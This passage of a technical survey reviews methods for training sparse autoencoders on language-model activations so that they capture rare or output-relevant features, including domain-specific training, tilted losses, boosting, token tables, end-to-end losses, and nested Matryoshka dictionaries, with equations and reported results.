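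In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin proposes instead that networks store information about how features combine in a second code within the same activations. A sum of independent features would miss this information, so adding more latents of the usual kind would not recover it.

The harm from reconstruction error is proportional to its size only on average, and a small error can still matter a great deal if it falls in directions that strongly affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers separated the part of a concept's representation that most directly affects the model's choice of words. That part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers on 59 percent of trials, while swapping everything else did so on only 5 percent. The experiment did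 not test SAE errors, and no one appears to have replicated it. But if the result holds more widely, an SAE could explain over 90 percent of the variance and still omit the part of a concept that most affects the output.

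## Changing which features get latents

An ordinary SAE favours features that would add a large squared error if left out, so a rare or weak feature can go without a latent even if the language model depends on it. Researchers have tried to change this by choosing different training text, altering the loss, or constraining how often latents fire. Some of these changes probably add features that the SAE had missed, while others mostly rearrange what it already represented.

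### Squared error and effect on the output

Suppose a reconstruction error $e$ slightly changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then approximately

$$\tfrac12\,e^\top F e$$

The matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction at that token. If the error consists of one missing feature with strength $a$ and direction $d$, the expression equals $a^2s$, where $s=\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ is the output's sensitivity to that feature. The average effect of leaving the feature out is therefore

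$$p\,\mathbb{E}[a^2 s]$$

This is the feature's error contribution with the sensitivity included. Squared error treats every direction as equally important.

For example, suppose two features each occur on one token in 1,000. One has strength 1 and sensitivity 0.5, and the other has strength 5 and sensitivity 0.01. Leaving out the weaker feature changes the output twice as much (0.0005 compared with 0.00025). But it adds only 0.001 to the reconstruction error, compared with 0.025 for the stronger feature, so an SAE with room for one more feature would represent the stronger one.

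*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, activations vary most along a direction that mainly separates the first token of a text from all the others. At later positions, the exact value along this direction hardly affects the model's output. Replacing it there with a value from another text gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variation.

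An ordinary SAE still reproduced this direction well, and 593 of its latents fell in a cluster whose directions pointed away from it. An SAE trained partly on the model's output had only 2 latents in that cluster. Some of the 593 were interpretable, so they may also have carried other information. Even so, the ordinary SAE clearly devoted capacity to variation that the model barely used.

### Training on narrower text

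The simplest way to make a rare feature more likely to get a latent is to train the SAE on text where the feature is common. If medical text made up 1 percent of a general dataset, a feature found only in medical text would be a hundred times more frequent in a purely medical dataset. If the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet applied, an SAE of the same width trained on the medical dataset could represent medical terms a hundred times rarer in general text.

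*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. At similar numbers of active latents, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of their latents were for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison included ones for "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

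These lists are examples, so they do not show how many medical features each SAE had. Some of the gain in explained variance may also come from the format of the text. About 94 percent of the dataset's examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put every example into a uniform layout. An SAE can reduce its error by learning that layout without learning any medicine. The dataset is also small, so a feature that occurs once per million tokens would appear only about 50 times during training.

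Training text also affects features unrelated to specialist vocabulary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs had features for refusing requests when trained on chat data but not when trained on ordinary pretraining text.

Researchers who want features for a narrow subject may not have enough text about it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a few examples, search a large general collection for similar passages, and fine-tune an existing SAE on the results. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text. Searching by meaning, with a model that turns passages into vectors, worked better than searching by shared words, and both worked better than fine-tuning on the whole web collection.

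To check for rare features, Muhamed and colleagues looked at which words each latent makes the language model more likely to produce. They counted a word as covered if it was among the top ten for at least one latent. The SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text covered more of the rare words in physics papers, many of them physics terms. This suggests the SAE gained features for physics, but a latent can promote a word without being dedicated to the concept that word names.

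They also tested whether the new latents helped remove gender bias from a classifier. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, but it was trained only on male professors and female nurses. The researchers switched off the latents most responsible for its use of gender, then measured its accuracy on male and female members of both professions. The table gives the accuracy for the group, out of these four, on which the classifier did worst. Without any intervention, it was 24.4 percent.

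| SAEs used | After switching off latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With full-width SAEs, retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the advantage of specialisation. The advantage remained in SAEs cut to their first 4,096 latents, as one would expect if specialisation fills gaps. However, discarding latents without retraining the SAE damages it in arbitrary ways, and fine-tuning on any text might repair some of that damage. Comparing these SAEs with ones fine-tuned for equally long on random text would show how much the choice of text mattered.

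### Giving more weight to poorly reconstructed tokens

Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the training loss combines tokens. Instead of the average over a batch of $N$ tokens with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

The number $t$, called the tilt, controls how much extra weight goes to tokens with high losses. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. At $t=1$, a token with a loss of 3 has about 7.4 times as much influence on training as one with a loss of 1. When $t$ is very large, only the token with the highest loss in each batch matters.

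A large tilt therefore makes a feature's frequency almost irrelevant within a batch, but its strength still matters. A missing feature of strength 5 can make its token the worst reconstructed in the batch, while a missing feature of strength 0.5 probably won't, even if the model depends on it. Tokens that are hard to reconstruct for other reasons, such as noise, also get more weight.

In a test on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 64 latents and a tilt of one billion had a lower maximum error on rare tokens than an ordinary SAE, but a slightly higher average error. Tilted fine-tuning on the physics text covered still more rare words, and a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted more accurately when they fire.

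However, the latents fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the SAE detects more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one. These rare concepts may therefore still lack dedicated latents. The tilted loss also takes more computation and can be numerically unstable, and very high or low sparsity can leave many latents inactive.

### Training a second SAE on the error

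Fine-tuning an SAE on new text can overwrite what it learned before. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by freezing the original SAE and training a small second one to predict its error on the new text. The second SAE receives the same activation $x$, but its target is $e=x-\hat{x}$. Adding its output $\hat{e}$ to the original reconstruction gives

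$$x\approx\hat{x}+\hat{e}$$

The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which fire per token. It has no decoder bias, so it changes nothing when none of its latents fire. Koriagin and colleagues trained one for each of three kinds of text, on a billion tokens each. The table gives the explained variance before and after adding each one.

| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B: before | Qwen 2.5 7B: after | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Llama 3.1 8B: after |
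|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

On general text, explained variance changed by less than 1 percent. The largest improvement was on Russian text in Qwen, where the original SAE had done worst. That SAE had been trained on educational web pages, so it plausibly lacked features for Russian.

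The choice of training text may matter more than training on the error. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 randomly initialised latents directly to the Qwen SAE and trained only those on the UN debates. Explained variance was the same, at 0.774, but the SAE used 64 active latents per token instead of 61 and did slightly worse on general text. Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the highest explained variance on the debates, 0.850, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

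The second SAE's latents were less similar to the original latents than the other methods' latents were, which is some evidence that they represent missing features. But a latent that only corrects the original SAE's mistakes on features that SAE already represents can also point in a direction unlike any existing latent. Testing the new latents on labelled chemistry concepts would help distinguish the two cases.

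### Taking common tokens out of the competition

Rare features compete for latents with very common ones. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that most latents in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small represent short, common sequences of tokens. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs of neighbouring tokens. Some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others, and the last few tokens determine much of an activation even in later layers. For both reasons, reconstructing these common sequences poorly would add a lot to the total error.

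Their remedy is a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}+T_t$$

where $T_t$ is the table's vector for the current token $t$. The table starts with the activation that the model computes for each token on its own, and training then adjusts it. Because the table supplies most of what depends only on the current token, a latent for that token would save little further error. Latents for features that depend on context then offer the larger gains.

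On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25 percent fewer active latents. Across the layers tested, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster. The table adds 3 to 5 percent to the training time for a given amount of data and roughly doubles the memory needed for common SAE sizes. It also helped on the larger Pythia-1.4B, although Dooms and Wilhelm trained those SAEs on only 70 million tokens.

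Fewer than 5 percent of latents now responded strongly to any single token shown without context, and more needed at least three tokens of context to fire. In a blind rating of 20 latents from each SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 for TopK SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the sample is too small to be definitive.

Some of the freed latents probably represent features that an ordinary SAE of the same width would miss. Copying them into an ordinary SAE and measuring the change in error, as in the stitching experiments, would test this directly. The table also has a drawback for words with several meanings. It supplies the same vector for "lead" whether the text is about metal or leadership, so latents may have to correct that vector in one or both cases.

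### Training on the model's output

None of the methods so far measures how much a feature affects the language model's output. Braun and colleagues do this by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction during training, running the rest of the model, and comparing the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$. Their end-to-end loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\sum_j z_j$$

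where the second term is an L1 penalty with weight $\phi$. The loss has no term for reconstruction error, and the language model's own weights stay fixed.

With an SAE trained this way, the model might reach the right output through unusual computations in its later layers. To discourage this, a second version also penalizes the average squared difference between the original and altered activations in all later layers. The table compares three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that degrade the model's predictions by similar amounts.

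| Training loss | Active latents per token | Alive latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer active latents than the ordinary SAE. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap in active latents.

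The plain end-to-end SAE is less trustworthy as a description of the network. Its reconstructions led to very different activations in later layers, and retraining it from a different random start gave quite different latents. The version that also matches later layers' activations largely avoided both problems.

Part of the saving came from merging latents that make fine distinctions. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "issued by", while the version matching later layers had latents for "by" or "from" across many contexts. It also had 48 latents in a cluster that responds mostly to the markers between documents, compared with 2 in the ordinary SAE. Some of its latents had no close counterpart in the ordinary SAE, and these are the best candidates for features that training on squared error had missed. Others may divide up the same information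 differently.

End-to-end training does not solve the problem of rare features. It brings the sensitivity $s$ into the loss, but the loss is still an average over tokens, so frequency matters as much as before. Omitting a feature that completely changes the output on one token in ten million still adds almost nothing to the average loss.

### Deciding how often each latent fires

A TopK SAE fixes how many latents fire on each token, which leaves some latents free never to fire. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, reverses the rule. In a Feature Choice SAE, each latent fires on a set number of tokens in every batch, namely those where its input is largest. The number for the latent of rank $i$ is

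$$m_i\propto\frac{1}{(i+\beta)^\alpha}$$

so a few latents fire often and most fire seldom. For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde estimates that $\alpha$ is about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. Training first uses a looser rule that limits only the total number of firings in a batch, and the Feature Choice rule comes in during fine-tuning.

Feature Choice SAEs preserved the language model's performance better than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Making all latents equally frequent instead worsened the result by more than 10 percent. This is good evidence against equal frequencies, but weaker evidence that features follow this particular curve, because Ayonrinde fitted the curve to the latents of existing SAEs.

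Ayonrinde reports no dead latents, even among 34 million. However, the rule makes latents fire whether or not they have learned anything useful. It can also prevent a latent from being dedicated to a very rare feature. The batches in these experiments contained 1,536 tokens, and a latent that fires at least once per batch fires at least 650 times for every occurrence of a feature found on one token in a million. Nearly all its firings must therefore be on something else. Much larger batches, or allowing latents to skip batches, would reduce this problem.

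The rule still selects the largest values. Ayonrinde notes that weak activations may be critically important in some contexts, and that current SAEs have difficulty capturing them.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the loss so that general features keep their latents. Their latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write it, apart from an extra term for dead latents, the loss is a sum over several prefix sizes $m$:

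$$\sum_{m}\left(\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2+\lambda S_m\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty.

Suppose a parent feature is present on 25 percent of tokens, and its child on 5 percent, always together with the parent. Both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. In an ordinary SAE with two latents and an L0 penalty, letting the child's latent fully absorb the parent saves $0.05\lambda$ without adding any error. Suppose the loss also includes a prefix that contains only the parent's latent. If this latent does not fire on the child's tokens, the prefix reconstructs neither feature there, and its error rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Absorption saves $0.05\lambda$ in both the prefix and the full set of latents, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.5.

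This can restore a dedicated latent for a frequent, general feature that an ordinary SAE would have absorbed, but it does not help with rare features. If features are independent and perpendicular, a feature's error contribution counts once for every prefix that lacks its latent. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the loss is then lowest when the features with the largest error contributions come first. The SAE as a whole still represents the same features as an ordinary one of equal width, but orders them differently.

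Besides being prone to hedging, Matryoshka SAEs cost more to train, because each prefix needs its own reconstruction.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, combine nested prefixes with a measure of each latent's effect on the output. For each sampled token, they multiply the latent's activation by the slope of the language model's loss along the latent's direction and take the absolute value. The latent's score is the 99th percentile of these values. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total score, then train a new SAE with those latents' encoder directions fixed.

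After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B using SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New SAEs built around these latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench scores. The procedure selects latents that training has already found, so it is better suited to identifying a stable set of important features than to discovering missing ones.

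The score also favours frequent features. As written, its formula takes the percentile over all sampled tokens, including those where the latent does not fire. A latent that fires on fewer than 1 percent of these tokens therefore scores zero, however strongly it affects the output when it fires.
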